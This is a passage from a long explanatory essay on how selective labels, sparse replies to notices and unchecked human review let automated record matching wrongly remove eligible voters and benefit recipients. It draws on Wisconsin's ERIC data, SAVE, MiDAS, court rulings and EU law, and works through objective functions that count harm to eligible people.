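In machine learning, a label is the correct answer for a case, such as whether a flagged voter was eligible. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes what happens when past decisions determine which cases have labels. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. A program tested only on them can look much better or worse than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since the 1980s. It arises when only some patients, often those doctors already suspect are ill, get the definitive test.

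Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The program then picks the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate equals a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released failed to return. Some Florida counties in 2000 kept voters whom others would have removed, which might have allowed a similar comparison. But contraction requires decision-makers to receive similar cases, and the counties had very different voters.

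An older theory, from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992), can be illustrated by an inspector who judges apples by their appearance and can find out whether one is good only by tasting it. If he rejects every spotted apple untasted, he will never learn that some spotted apples are good. One of the paper's algorithms, which *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapts to another task, randomly selects some of the apples it would have skipped for tasting.

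*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if some available rule makes no mistakes, any task that can be learned from this one-sided feedback can be learned without randomness. A search by name and birthdate doesn't meet that condition, because no rule can tell the two Robert Hayeses apart.

Wrongful decisions are easier to detect in the voter search than in lending. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that come into being only after a favorable decision. Loan repayment is the second kind, so nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Voter eligibility is the first kind. Hayes is eligible whether or not the office removes him, so the office can find out that he is eligible by investigating.

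### Training on past removals

If an office trains its next matcher on its own removals, past mistakes can cause new ones. In the invented search of 5 million voters, the software flagged 2,900 people, of whom 2,000 were eligible. Suppose the office removes all 2,900, one in twenty of the eligible voters complains, and the office records every uncontested removal as a correct match. Its training data will then contain 2,800 matches labeled correct and 100 labeled false. Only 31 percent of the flags were right, but the next model would be trained as if 97 percent were.

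Leaving out the uncontested cases doesn't fully solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the first model approves only the 10 percent who have a certain trait. All of them repay, and the lender learns nothing about the other 90 percent. Retraining on these results makes the model as confident as its settings allow that the trait matters, so it continues to reject everyone else. The model is extremely simple, so the example proves that this failure can happen but doesn't show that it is common.

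In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that, with fixed thresholds, if the first rule wrongly excludes a group, a later rule can look best on the resulting data while still excluding that group. They recommend making some decisions at random so that no kind of case is always rejected.

The payments company Stripe ran into this problem when it retrained its fraud model a year after the first version. The method was the same, but the results were much worse. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, says the main cause was that the first model's blocking had changed the data, though people often suspect in such cases that fraudsters have adapted.

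Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm from wrongful flags. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied classifiers retrained on a mix of human labels and their own outputs, and found that retraining could improve accuracy while increasing bias.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each missing label a range of plausible probabilities and training the model for the worst case within those ranges. In a lending simulation, a model trained this way performed almost as well as one trained with every label. But the method works best when the ranges are narrow, and an office needs outside evidence to narrow them.

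### Wisconsin's second set of poll books

Wisconsin produced such evidence almost by accident. In October 2017 the interstate data-sharing group ERIC told the state that 341,855 registered voters might have moved. The state sent each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 replied that they were still eligible at the same address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the roll. Most states must wait two federal general elections before removing voters this way, but Wisconsin is exempt because it has long let people register on Election Day.

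Some of the removed voters came to vote in the February 2018 primary. By the end of March, the state had restored 12,133 registrations because it doubted the data used to remove them. It listed most of the other suspected movers in separate poll books for the April, August and November elections. These voters could vote after signing the book to certify that they still lived at their old address.

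ERIC's membership agreement kept the list of suspected movers secret, but Wisconsin's poll books are public. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues used these books to measure how often the flags were wrong. They requested the books from the 20 largest municipalities, 31 of the next 124 and 86 of the 1,713 smallest, then weighted the results to represent the whole state. They looked up each suspected mover in the statewide voter files from before and after the elections. Anyone who had voted without changing address had evidently not moved.

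The sampled books contained 60,145 people, of whom 1,695 had voted from the address that ERIC considered out of date. The researchers estimated that 9,015 of the 259,650 people in all the books had done so, or 3.5 percent, give or take about one percentage point. About 730 more had voted from the flagged address under a new registration number, which raised the share to about 4 percent.

The true error rate must be higher because many people who hadn't moved also didn't vote. About 41 percent of registered voters in Wisconsin voted in at least one of the three elections under their existing registration number. If the wrongly flagged people voted at that rate, the 9,015 would represent about 22,000 who hadn't moved, or 8 percent of those in the books. Huber and colleagues found a similar rate, about 9 percent, among the suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin. They think 9 percent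 is probably too high for the whole group because people who vote after moving are harder to trace.

The books also left out everyone whose error had already come to light. Adding those people gives a minimum for the original list:

| How the error came to light | People | Share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The voter answered the postcard | 6,153 | 1.8% |
| The state restored the registration over doubtful data | 12,133 | 3.5% |
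| The voter used the flagged address in 2018 | about 9,700 | 2.9% |
| Total | about 28,000 | 8.2% |

Only 22 percent of these people had answered the postcard. Some of those whose registrations the state restored may have moved, but excluding that group raises the figure only to 39 percent. Failure to respond was therefore poor evidence that a flag was correct. Huber and colleagues mention reports that some people took the postcards for junk mail or a scam, and that others never received them. The 83,743 postcards returned as undeliverable are better evidence of a move than no response.

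White voters in the books were less likely than minority voters to be there by mistake. About 2.7 percent of white voters voted from the flagged address, compared with 6.5 percent of minority voters. The gap was largest for Black voters and smaller for Hispanic voters, while Asian voters did not differ significantly from white voters. Differences in turnout don't explain the gap, because it remained among suspected movers who voted. The researchers inferred race from surnames and neighborhoods, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

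The researchers expected apartment buildings and large households to account for some of the gap, since both make addresses harder to compare, but neither did. They suspect frequent moves are the cause, because someone who leaves an address and later returns can have a more recent record from somewhere else, but they had no moving histories to test this. The Guardian's *Rightwing group nearly forced Wisconsin to purge thousands of eligible voters* found a similar pattern in a later list, with more wrongful flags in non-white and low-income zip codes.

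Huber and colleagues recommend treating an ERIC flag as evidence that someone might have moved. Most of the people ERIC flagged had moved, so the researchers don't conclude that states should stop using it.

### What can an office infer from silence?

Most offices have no second set of poll books and must rely on replies. Suppose an office flags 1,000 people. Of these, 150 prove that the flag is wrong, staff confirm that 250 flags are right, and 600 people don't answer. If none of the silent people were wrongly flagged, 15 percent of the flags are wrong. If all of them were, 75 percent are. With *N* people flagged, *W* proven wrong and *S* silent,

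*W*/*N* ≤ share of wrongful flags ≤ (*W* + *S*)/*N*.

The width of this range is *S*/*N*, the share of flagged people who didn't answer. Flagging ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if the same share didn't answer. The range for Denton County's 84 SAVE flags was as wide as 14 to 83 percent because about 69 percent of the people flagged didn't answer.

Suppose an office flags 1,000 people, settles 400 of the cases, and finds that 150 of those flags were wrong. The other 600 people never respond. If the office treats their silence as confirmation that the flags were correct, it will report an error rate of 15 percent, the lowest possible figure. If it counts only the settled cases, it will report 37.5 percent, which is right only if the silent people were wrongly flagged at the same rate as those whose cases were settled.

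Officials can narrow the range by assuming that people who didn't reply aren't too different from those who did. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops such methods for cases with missing outcomes. For example, if the wrongful share among people who didn't reply is between half and twice the 37.5 percent among those who did, the overall share is between 26 and 60 percent. This range is more useful than 15 to 75 percent, but it depends entirely on an assumption that officials can't test from the replies.

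Following up a random sample of the silent people requires no such assumption. Suppose staff investigate 60 of the 600 and find that 18 were wrongly flagged. That suggests about 180 of the 600 were, which would make about 33 percent of the original flags wrong, or roughly 26 to 40 percent allowing for sampling error. If staff can't settle 6 of the other 42 cases, there could be another 60 wrongful flags among the 600, and the estimate becomes 33 to 39 percent before sampling error. The sample must be random, because investigating only the people who are easiest to reach would recreate the original problem.

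*Hidden Tails* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the average harm in the worst cases and to deciding where more outcome data would help most. An office might then follow up first with voters who haven't responded and would lose their vote in an election next month.

### Checking a sample before acting

An office can measure wrongful flags better by checking a random sample of all flags before removing anyone. If a share *p* of the flags is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen flags include no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, this chance is just under 5 percent, so 300 checks without an error give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate after *n* checks without an error is about 3/*n*, however long the list is. If the office finds one error, it needs about 475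 checks in total to support the same 1 percent limit.

Finding a serious problem takes far fewer checks. In Texas, at least a fifth of SAVE's flags were wrong. If a fifth of flags are wrong, 14 thorough checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

Checking flags mainly takes staff time, because reviewers need evidence that the software didn't have, such as a prison photograph or a court file. If reviewers recognize only half of the wrongful flags, 300 checks that find no errors support an upper limit of 2 percent on the share of flags that are wrongful, instead of 1 percent. Reviewers must also ask whether the person should be removed, not only whether the records match. If they had checked only the match, they would have approved Virginia's removals for probation violations. A sample of flags also provides no information about the disqualified people whom the search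 missed.

According to *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023), a team member at one email security company examines 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails every working day to estimate the system's precision. The company also collects complaints, but it can't use them for this estimate because some customers report many more errors than others.

A sample helps only if the office acts on the result. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, 39 percent of the parents whose child benefit was stopped were eligible, and HMRC expanded the program anyway. An office should decide beforehand what error rate would make it stop the search.

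### Planting records and holding back action

An office can also plant records of people it knows to be eligible and count how many the software flags. This takes little work once the records exist, but the false positive rate it measures is usually tiny, so the office needs many records. At the invented search's rate of 0.04 percent, 2,500 ordinary planted records would produce about one flag. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the office would need to plant about 300,000 records and get no flags.

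The office could learn more by planting hard cases, such as twins, namesakes of prisoners, and recently naturalized citizens with old Social Security records. The results would show which errors the software makes, but not how common they are on the real roll. They would also miss any kind of error that nobody thought to plant a case for. Huyut's synthetic bank customers were planted records too, though he used them to compare models, not to audit a working bank. Their faulty birthdates show that planted records also need checking.

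An operator can detect some errors only by not acting on a flag. Manapat explains how Stripe can let through a random 5 percent of the payments it would have blocked. Suppose its model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe allows 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 80 percent. Each allowed payment represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. If it missed another 10,000, it would have caught about 89 percent of all frauds.

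Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com (2021) say in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that online businesses commonly use such control groups. The cost is high because the business knowingly lets some fraud through. Manapat suggests reducing it by allowing more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores, then weighting each allowed payment by one divided by its chance of being allowed. This would be risky in record matching, because twins and people with common names can be wrongly matched with very high scores, and the office would check very few of those cases.

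If the invented state took no action against a random 5 percent of its 2,900 flagged voters, about 100 eligible people and 45 disqualified people would stay on the roll. If the disqualified people voted at the same 13 percent rate as Iowa's noncitizens, the audit would allow about six unlawful votes.

Holding back action works best for suspected movers, because someone who votes from the old address and certifies that they live there gives good evidence against the flag. Federal law already creates a similar opportunity by letting suspected movers vote during the waiting period. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025), in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, point out that the law sets no comparable procedure for people flagged as noncitizens. Waiting would reveal less about them, since casting a ballot doesn't show that someone is a citizen. The office would still have to investigate, so it may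 as well check a sample of these flags before removing anyone.

### Errors by name and by group

An average can hide large differences between voters. A match on a common name is much less likely to be right than one on a rare name, so an office should group its flags by how many voters share the same full name and take a separate random sample from each group.

The office should do the same for ethnic groups and for naturalized citizens. A single sample of 300 may include only 15 people from a small group, and 15 clean checks would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 18 percent in that group. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, the office would need about 300 clean checks for each group, which may be more flags than a small county has. It may also have to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, as Huber and colleagues did.

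Complaints are a poor substitute for these samples. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 flags, 200 of them wrong. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged people complain in the first group and a twentieth in the second, the office will receive 40 complaints from the first and 10 from the second. It might then conclude that its software wrongly flags four times as many people in the first group.

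## Do notice, appeals and human review protect the people who are flagged?

People can complain only if they know they have been flagged, and agencies usually tell them by letter. In 2012 Ohio sent letters to about 1.5 million registered voters who it thought had probably moved. About 60,000 replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not, while more than a million didn't reply. Justice Stephen Breyer cited these numbers in his dissent in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio remove people from its voter rolls if they neither answered the letter nor voted in the next four years.

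About a fifth of the voters answered Ohio's letters, and response rates elsewhere were similar or lower. In Miami-Dade, 18 percent of suspected felons responded in 2000. In Wisconsin, fewer than 2 percent of suspected movers wrote back in 2017 to say they still lived at the same address.

In October 2026, North Carolina's election board sent a milder letter to 1,392 voters whom SAVE had flagged (Knutson and Rice, 2026, *North Carolina sends vague letter to voters flagged by citizenship database*). The letter explained how to prove citizenship or ask for removal, and the board said that replying was voluntary and that the letter itself didn't cancel anyone's registration. If SAVE was wrong as often as it was in Texas, at least 290 of these people were citizens. But the letters went out three weeks before the election and didn't make clear whether someone who ignored them could still vote.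 A citizen who couldn't find a birth certificate in time might have stayed at home.

### Notice under the National Voter Registration Act

How well a letter protects people depends mostly on what the office does when nobody answers. The National Voter Registration Act (NVRA) handles this well for suspected movers. If an election office thought that Robert Hayes had moved, it would have to send him a notice with a prepaid return card. If he confirmed that he had left the office's area, it could remove him at once. If he had moved within it, the office would have to update his address instead. If he didn't reply, he could still vote through the second federal general election after the notice, and voting would keep him on the roll.

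A wrongful flag therefore does little harm to a regular voter, even one who never opens the letter. But because of the waiting period, many people who really have moved stay on the roll for years. Morse and colleagues object that offices must wait even when they have excellent evidence of a move. They recommend stronger protection where the evidence is weaker, which would give Hayes more protection than most movers because the match against him was so weak. They also recommend giving people flagged as noncitizens, who have no waiting period, a chance to affirm their citizenship before removal.

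Indiana passed a law to skip the notice for movers and have officials cancel registrations immediately on a Crosscheck match. In *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the law. *Written Statement of Sophia Lin Lakin* (Lakin, 2021) describes the case on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped bring it. The judges wrote that a name is on the roll "only because a voter took the trouble to put it there." They held that a match from a third party's database doesn't count as a request from the voter. Before removing a suspected mover, the state must hear from that voter directly or send a notice and wait.

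Six months later Indiana passed a new law that withdrew the state from Crosscheck and set up its own matching program. A district court found that program "functionally identical" to the old one and blocked the law. In July 2021 the Seventh Circuit held that the new law also violated the Act. By then, litigation over the two laws had lasted almost four years. The rulings do not help Hayes, because nobody suspected Hayes of moving.

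### The 90-day ban

The NVRA also requires states to finish any program to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters" at least 90 days before a federal election. Lo (2026) explains in *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* that Congress wanted to give eligible voters removed by mistake time to fix the problem. During those 90 days, a state may still remove people who have died, people who have asked to be removed and, where state law provides for it, people who have lost the right to vote because of a conviction or mental incapacity.

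On the first day of the 90-day period before the 2024 election, Virginia's governor ordered daily removals from the voter rolls of people who hadn't verified their citizenship to the motor vehicle department. Lower courts found that the program probably broke the law, but the Supreme Court let Virginia keep the removed voters off its rolls without giving a reason. Virginia settled the case in 2026, and a new governor ordered the state to finish such programs before the 90-day period begins.

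The Supreme Court took up the question again in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota* (2026), which concerns an Arizona law for cancelling noncitizens' registrations. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2025 that the law violates the ban "to the extent" that it "authorizes systematic cancellation" within the 90 days (quoted in Ballotpedia). The Court scheduled arguments for 8 December 2026 (Reiter, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Major Voting Rights Case on December 8*), and Lo expects a decision in 2027.

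One argument for Arizona is that the ban doesn't cover noncitizens. The Heritage Foundation points out that the paragraph just before the ban deals entirely with people who have moved. A better version of the argument is that the NVRA doesn't include being a noncitizen among the reasons a state may remove a registered voter. If the Act's removal rules applied to noncitizens, a state might never be able to remove one, which Congress can't have wanted.

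The reply is that the ban covers "any program" to remove ineligible voters and that its exceptions don't mention noncitizens. The Eleventh Circuit read it that way in *Arcia* (2014), a case about Florida's use of SAVE. The ban's purpose also favors that reading, because Congress was trying to protect eligible people from mistakes, and when a program aimed at noncitizens flags someone by mistake, that person is a citizen.

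Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio also argue that they remove people individually, not systematically. Under current Justice Department guidance, the ban covers challenges based on large-scale computer matching but not removals based on individualized information. A removal that starts with a bulk search and ends with a clerk looking at one name is hard to classify. *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection* (Rivas, 2026) reports that federal officials told Nevada they had "kind of already completed the systematic part" and that the state could now review the names individually. According to Nevada, everyone on that list was a citizen.

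If a removal counts as individual whenever someone reviews the names one at a time, the ban would stop almost nothing, because every bulk search produces a list of names that can be reviewed that way. A better rule would require evidence about the particular person that didn't come from the bulk search, such as a signed statement or a recent immigration file.

### Checking before the letter

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers some federal benefits. When a federal agency's matching program suggests that someone shouldn't receive one of these benefits, the agency generally can't cut the payment until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it found and give them a chance to contest it, usually for at least 30 days.

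If the match concerns money or property, the agency has to check how much there is, whether the person really had the use of it, and when. This check would have helped Bismillah Bee in Telangana, because someone would have had to ask whether her husband really had the car before stopping the food. A person's failure to reply matters less under this rule than in Miami-Dade, because the agency must find its own evidence before it sends the letter.

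The law covers only matching for federal benefits and federal personnel records, so it doesn't protect voters and didn't apply to Crosscheck or TransUnion's alerts. It also exempts matching for tax administration and some criminal investigations. An agency's own board can waive verification for limited information about benefits if it has a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. That exception is risky where real cases are rare, as in the SAVE searches.

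Agencies sometimes fail to make further checks even when they are required to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined SAVE before its expansion, when agencies mainly used it for benefits and licenses. GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017) covers 86.6 million searches over five years. In 14.1 million of them, SAVE could not determine the person's status and prompted the agency to request a further check, which cost 50 cents. Agencies didn't request it in 8.5 million of those cases, or 60 percent. That share rose from 56 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2016.

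Some of these omissions were harmless. Applicants may have withdrawn, or shown a different document that let the agency run a new search. USCIS didn't record the reasons, so GAO couldn't determine how many people lost a benefit because nobody checked. But many agencies routinely skipped the step. GAO reports that 57 percent of the agencies skipped it at least half the time, and the share calculated from its yearly counts is higher, at 63 to 70 percent. About 14 percent never completed it. Two county offices responsible for voter registration were among the agencies that almost never completed it in 2016.

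Confusing instructions were part of the cause. One section of the SAVE guide said that agencies "must" request the further check, while another said that it "may" be necessary to enter more information. Of 40 agencies that USCIS monitored for skipping the check, only 4 improved. A rule that requires verification therefore needs software that blocks the adverse decision until someone enters the result.

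### Appeals and corrections

When SAVE wrongly failed to verify someone, that person faced a longer process than the agency that had skipped the check. According to GAO, applicants first had to correct their immigration record with the right part of the Department of Homeland Security, then appeal to the agency that had refused the benefit. Applicants who didn't know what was wrong with their record had to file a formal request for a copy. In 2016, GAO staff tried to follow the instructions on the government's fact sheet and concluded that the correction system was largely ineffective and unlikely to work in time. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations, so the process may have improved since.

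A deadline makes appeals even less useful. In West Bengal, the tribunals had decided only a few of the appeals by the time the election was over.

Many eligible people also can't quickly prove that they are eligible. Morse and colleagues cite surveys in which 9 percent of eligible American voters lacked easy access to proof of citizenship and 52 percent of registered voters had no valid passport in their current legal name. One election official told them that replacing a birth certificate can take several weeks. In *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Program System of Records Notice*, a comment for the Texas Civil Rights Project, Blair and van Dijk (2025) write that in some large Texas counties at least a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged had already given the state proof of citizenship when they registered.

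From 2013 Kansas required new voters to document their citizenship, and over about two years the rule blocked roughly 31,000 applicants, or 12 percent of the total. A federal court found that more than 99 percent of the people whose applications were suspended were citizens. The rule didn't involve matching, but giving a flagged voter 30 days to find documents also treats missing paperwork as a sign that the person is ineligible.

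### Michigan's fraud software

Having staff approve each flag seems like an obvious protection, and Michigan is a rare case where decisions made with and without that approval can be compared. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports. MiDAS often spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had earned money only in the first month, then lost the job and claimed benefits, could appear to have hidden income.

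The software sent people suspected of fraud a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty without any human decision. The penalty could be four times the benefits, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed fraud findings made up to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

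| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts cite a 93 percent error rate, which comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 automated cases. An error here means a finding of fraud against someone who had not committed it, though some of these people may have been overpaid by mistake.

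Cases with staff involvement turned out much better, but the staff may not be the reason. They may have handled different kinds of cases, such as those in which the person had answered the questionnaire. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the screen.

Suppose, though, that both groups had started with the same mix, 15 real cases of fraud and 85 false ones in every hundred, and that staff dismissed none of the real ones. To get the share of wrong findings down to 44 percent, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 false cases, or 86 percent. Even then, nearly half of the people they found guilty would be innocent. When most flags are wrong, even careful reviewers can't make the list safe to act on unless they catch almost every error.

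### Experiments with human reviewers

Most reviewers probably catch fewer than 86 percent. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from a program. They were about as likely to follow a program that discriminated as one that didn't. An office therefore can't rely on reviewers to notice that its software treats one group unfairly.

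For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions under different task designs. Participants who had to correct the errors they found, rather than only report them, accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Telangana's officials also faced extra work when they disagreed with the software, because they had to justify overruling it but not agreeing with it. When clearing a flag takes much more work than confirming it, some reviewers will confirm flags they doubt.

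It also matters whether reviewers see the software's advice before or after they make their own judgment. In two experiments published by Agudo and colleagues in 2024, participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it first than when they saw it afterwards. An election office could therefore ask a clerk to decide whether two records match before showing the software's score.

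These participants were making simulated decisions, and none were comparing voter records. Evidence from a real court is more encouraging about human judgment. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a program's risk assessment in randomly chosen bail cases. The judge did better than the program alone would have, but seeing the assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions.

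Reviewers have done best when they could check information the software had not used, as Leon County's staff did with Florida's felon list and Potter County's officials did with SAVE's flags in Texas. A clerk who can only compare Hayes's name and birthdate with the prisoner's can't judge the match more accurately than the software.

Accurate reviewers can still make errors that mostly harm the people they check. GAO reports that SAVE's analysts were about 99 percent accurate in 2015, and that quality checks that year found 38 errors. In 30 of these, the analyst had failed to find a status the person had, and in the other 8, the analyst had confirmed a status that didn't exist. This may be partly because most applicants have a valid status, so analysts have more chances to miss one.

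### Passing the decision along

A check also fails if each office assumes another is doing it. The federal government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (July 2026) attributed some of the alleged harm from SAVE to "the independent decisions of state officials." Texas left the checking to its counties, as Florida had in 2000, and one county official complained of "blindly canceling voters" without knowing why SAVE had flagged them. The county then sent flagged voters a letter that left them to prove the flag was wrong.

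Each of these positions is reasonable by itself. The federal government can't see a county's registration forms, a state can't interview every voter, and a county clerk has good reason to think a federal database has more immigration information than the clerk does. But the flag can look better supported at each step, even though nobody has added evidence.

Suppose the invented state's 2,000 wrongful flags pass through three offices in turn, and each office catches half of the wrongful flags it checks. If each office checks every flag that reaches it, 250 wrongful flags get through. If each office checks only 40 percent, the rate at which agencies requested SAVE's further check, it catches a fifth of the wrongful flags that reach it, and 1,024 get through.

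### The European rules

European law deals with this problem more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Michigan's automatic fraud findings would be a clear example of such a decision.

In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could hold nobody to account, since the bank doesn't know how the agency reached the score and the agency says it made no decision. By the same reasoning, whoever produces a flag in record matching would share responsibility when the next office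 nearly always acts on it.

The right has large exceptions. A company can automate a decision that is necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to, and a government can pass a law that allows automation with suitable safeguards. An agency can also avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that this person must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a clerk who approves every flag doesn't count. But an affected person would find it hard to learn how carefully the clerk had reviewed their case.

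The EU's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this check disproportionate. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

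Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because both reviewers may be fooled by the same look-alikes. If each wrongly confirms 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9 percent. But suppose a fifth of the false matches are such close look-alikes that everyone confirms them, and each reviewer independently confirms an eighth of the rest. Each reviewer still wrongly confirms 30 percent, but now both confirm the same false match 21 percent of the time. Look-alikes are common in this work because the software selects them. When White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of similar faces from a passport office's system, participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and trained passport officers did no better than students. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

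The two-person rule wouldn't cover a search by name and birthdate, because that isn't biometric. A fixed rule like Florida's might fall outside the AI Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The limit on automated decisions applies to simple software too.

### Combining the safeguards

The hypothetical search of 5 million voters, with its 2,000 wrongful flags, gives a rough idea of which safeguards protect the most people. Suppose that 20 percent of wrongly flagged people answer a letter, about the rate in Ohio and Miami-Dade, and that 60 percent would have voted. Suppose also that a second source of evidence, such as a prison photograph, clears 90 percent of the wrongful flags, and that poll workers can restore 90 percent of the wrongly removed voters who turn up.

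| Procedure | Eligible people removed | Lawful votes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, then removal if there is no reply | 1,600 | 960 |
| Letter, with reinstatement at the polls | 1,600 | 96 |
| Second source, then letter | 160 | 96 |
| Second source, letter and reinstatement at the polls | 160 | about 10 |

A letter alone prevents only a fifth of the removals. The second source and reinstatement at the polls save the same number of votes in this example, but only the second source also spares 1,800 people from having to defend themselves. Reinstatement doesn't help someone who reads the letter, thinks they have lost their vote and stays at home. A poor second source, however, could also clear some of the disqualified people.

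The second source has to be independent of the first. A driver's license record that predates someone's naturalization would repeat SAVE's error, while a copy of the naturalization certificate would correct it. Jury forms are also weak evidence because, as Morse and colleagues note, some people falsely claim to be noncitizens to avoid jury duty.

Contacting people before acting matters most when the loss begins at once. A voter removed from the rolls in February and restored in June may lose nothing if there was no election in between, but the British parents whose child benefit stopped had less money from the first missed payment. If the tax authority had waited a month for a reply, it would have paid some people who were abroad, but it could have tried to recover that money.

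Some people will never reply, appeal or turn up, so an office that finds a fault in its data or rules should restore everyone it removed because of that fault, without waiting for each person to ask. Missouri did something close to this after SAVE's results were corrected. The office needs a record of why it removed each person so that it knows whom to restore, and it has to act quickly. About half of Florida's counties still hadn't reported finishing two years after the state agreed to restore its wrongly removed voters.

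## How should an AI system's objective count harm to absent people?

Notice, appeals and human review correct a list after software makes it. Developers can also change the objective, the quantity that training or tuning pushes a system to minimize or maximize. If a state's objective counts only the disqualified voters the system finds, putting Robert Hayes on the list does not worsen the system's score.

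### The missing term

Let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if person *i* is disqualified and 0 if they are eligible. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the system removes them and 0 if it leaves them alone. Rewarding a system for each case it finds amounts to minimizing

loss = Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*),

which is the number of disqualified people left on the roll. Hayes is eligible, so his part of the sum is 0 whether or not the system removes him. The system could get a perfect score by removing all 5 million voters. An office would stop long before that, perhaps because removals take staff time, but then it would be protecting its budget and not its voters.

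The repair is a second term for eligible people:

loss = Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *a<sub>i</sub>*) + *w* Σ *h<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *y<sub>i</sub>*)*a<sub>i</sub>*.

The weight *w* is the cost ratio from the least-cost formula, and *h<sub>i</sub>* adjusts for how much a particular person would lose. For example, *h<sub>i</sub>* might be 1 for someone removed a month before an election and 0.1 for someone the office could restore well before the next election.

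The new term does little good if the values of *y* come from past removals. When the invented state removed everyone it had flagged and waited for complaints, it recorded only 100 of the 2,000 wrongful removals as mistakes. Judged against those records, a new system that repeated all 2,900 removals would appear to make 100 errors, while a perfect system would appear to make 1,900. Even if each recorded mistake counted tenfold, the penalty would be 1,000 for repeating every removal and 1,900 for the perfect system. The term protects only people whose wrongful removals were recorded, so it needs the true outcomes for a random sample of flags, which an audit can supply.

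### One list, four rules

Suppose the state now has good outcome data and can sort its 2,900 flags by the strength of the match.

| Match | Flags | Disqualified | Eligible | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| Middling | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Weak | 2,000 | 85 | 1,915 | 4% |
| Total | 2,900 | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |

The weak matches include people like Hayes, who share a common name and a birthdate with a prisoner. Below, leaving a disqualified person on the roll costs 1 unit and *h* is 1 for everyone. The 100 disqualified people the search never flagged are left out because no rule for handling flags can affect them.

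#### A weighted cost

With *w* set at 10, removing only the strong matches gives a total error cost of 455 units, with 405 from the disqualified people who stay and 50 from the five eligible people who are removed. The total is 900 for removing nobody, 935 for removing both the strong and middling matches, and 20,000 for removing everyone. Choosing the lowest total applies the same least-cost threshold to groups.

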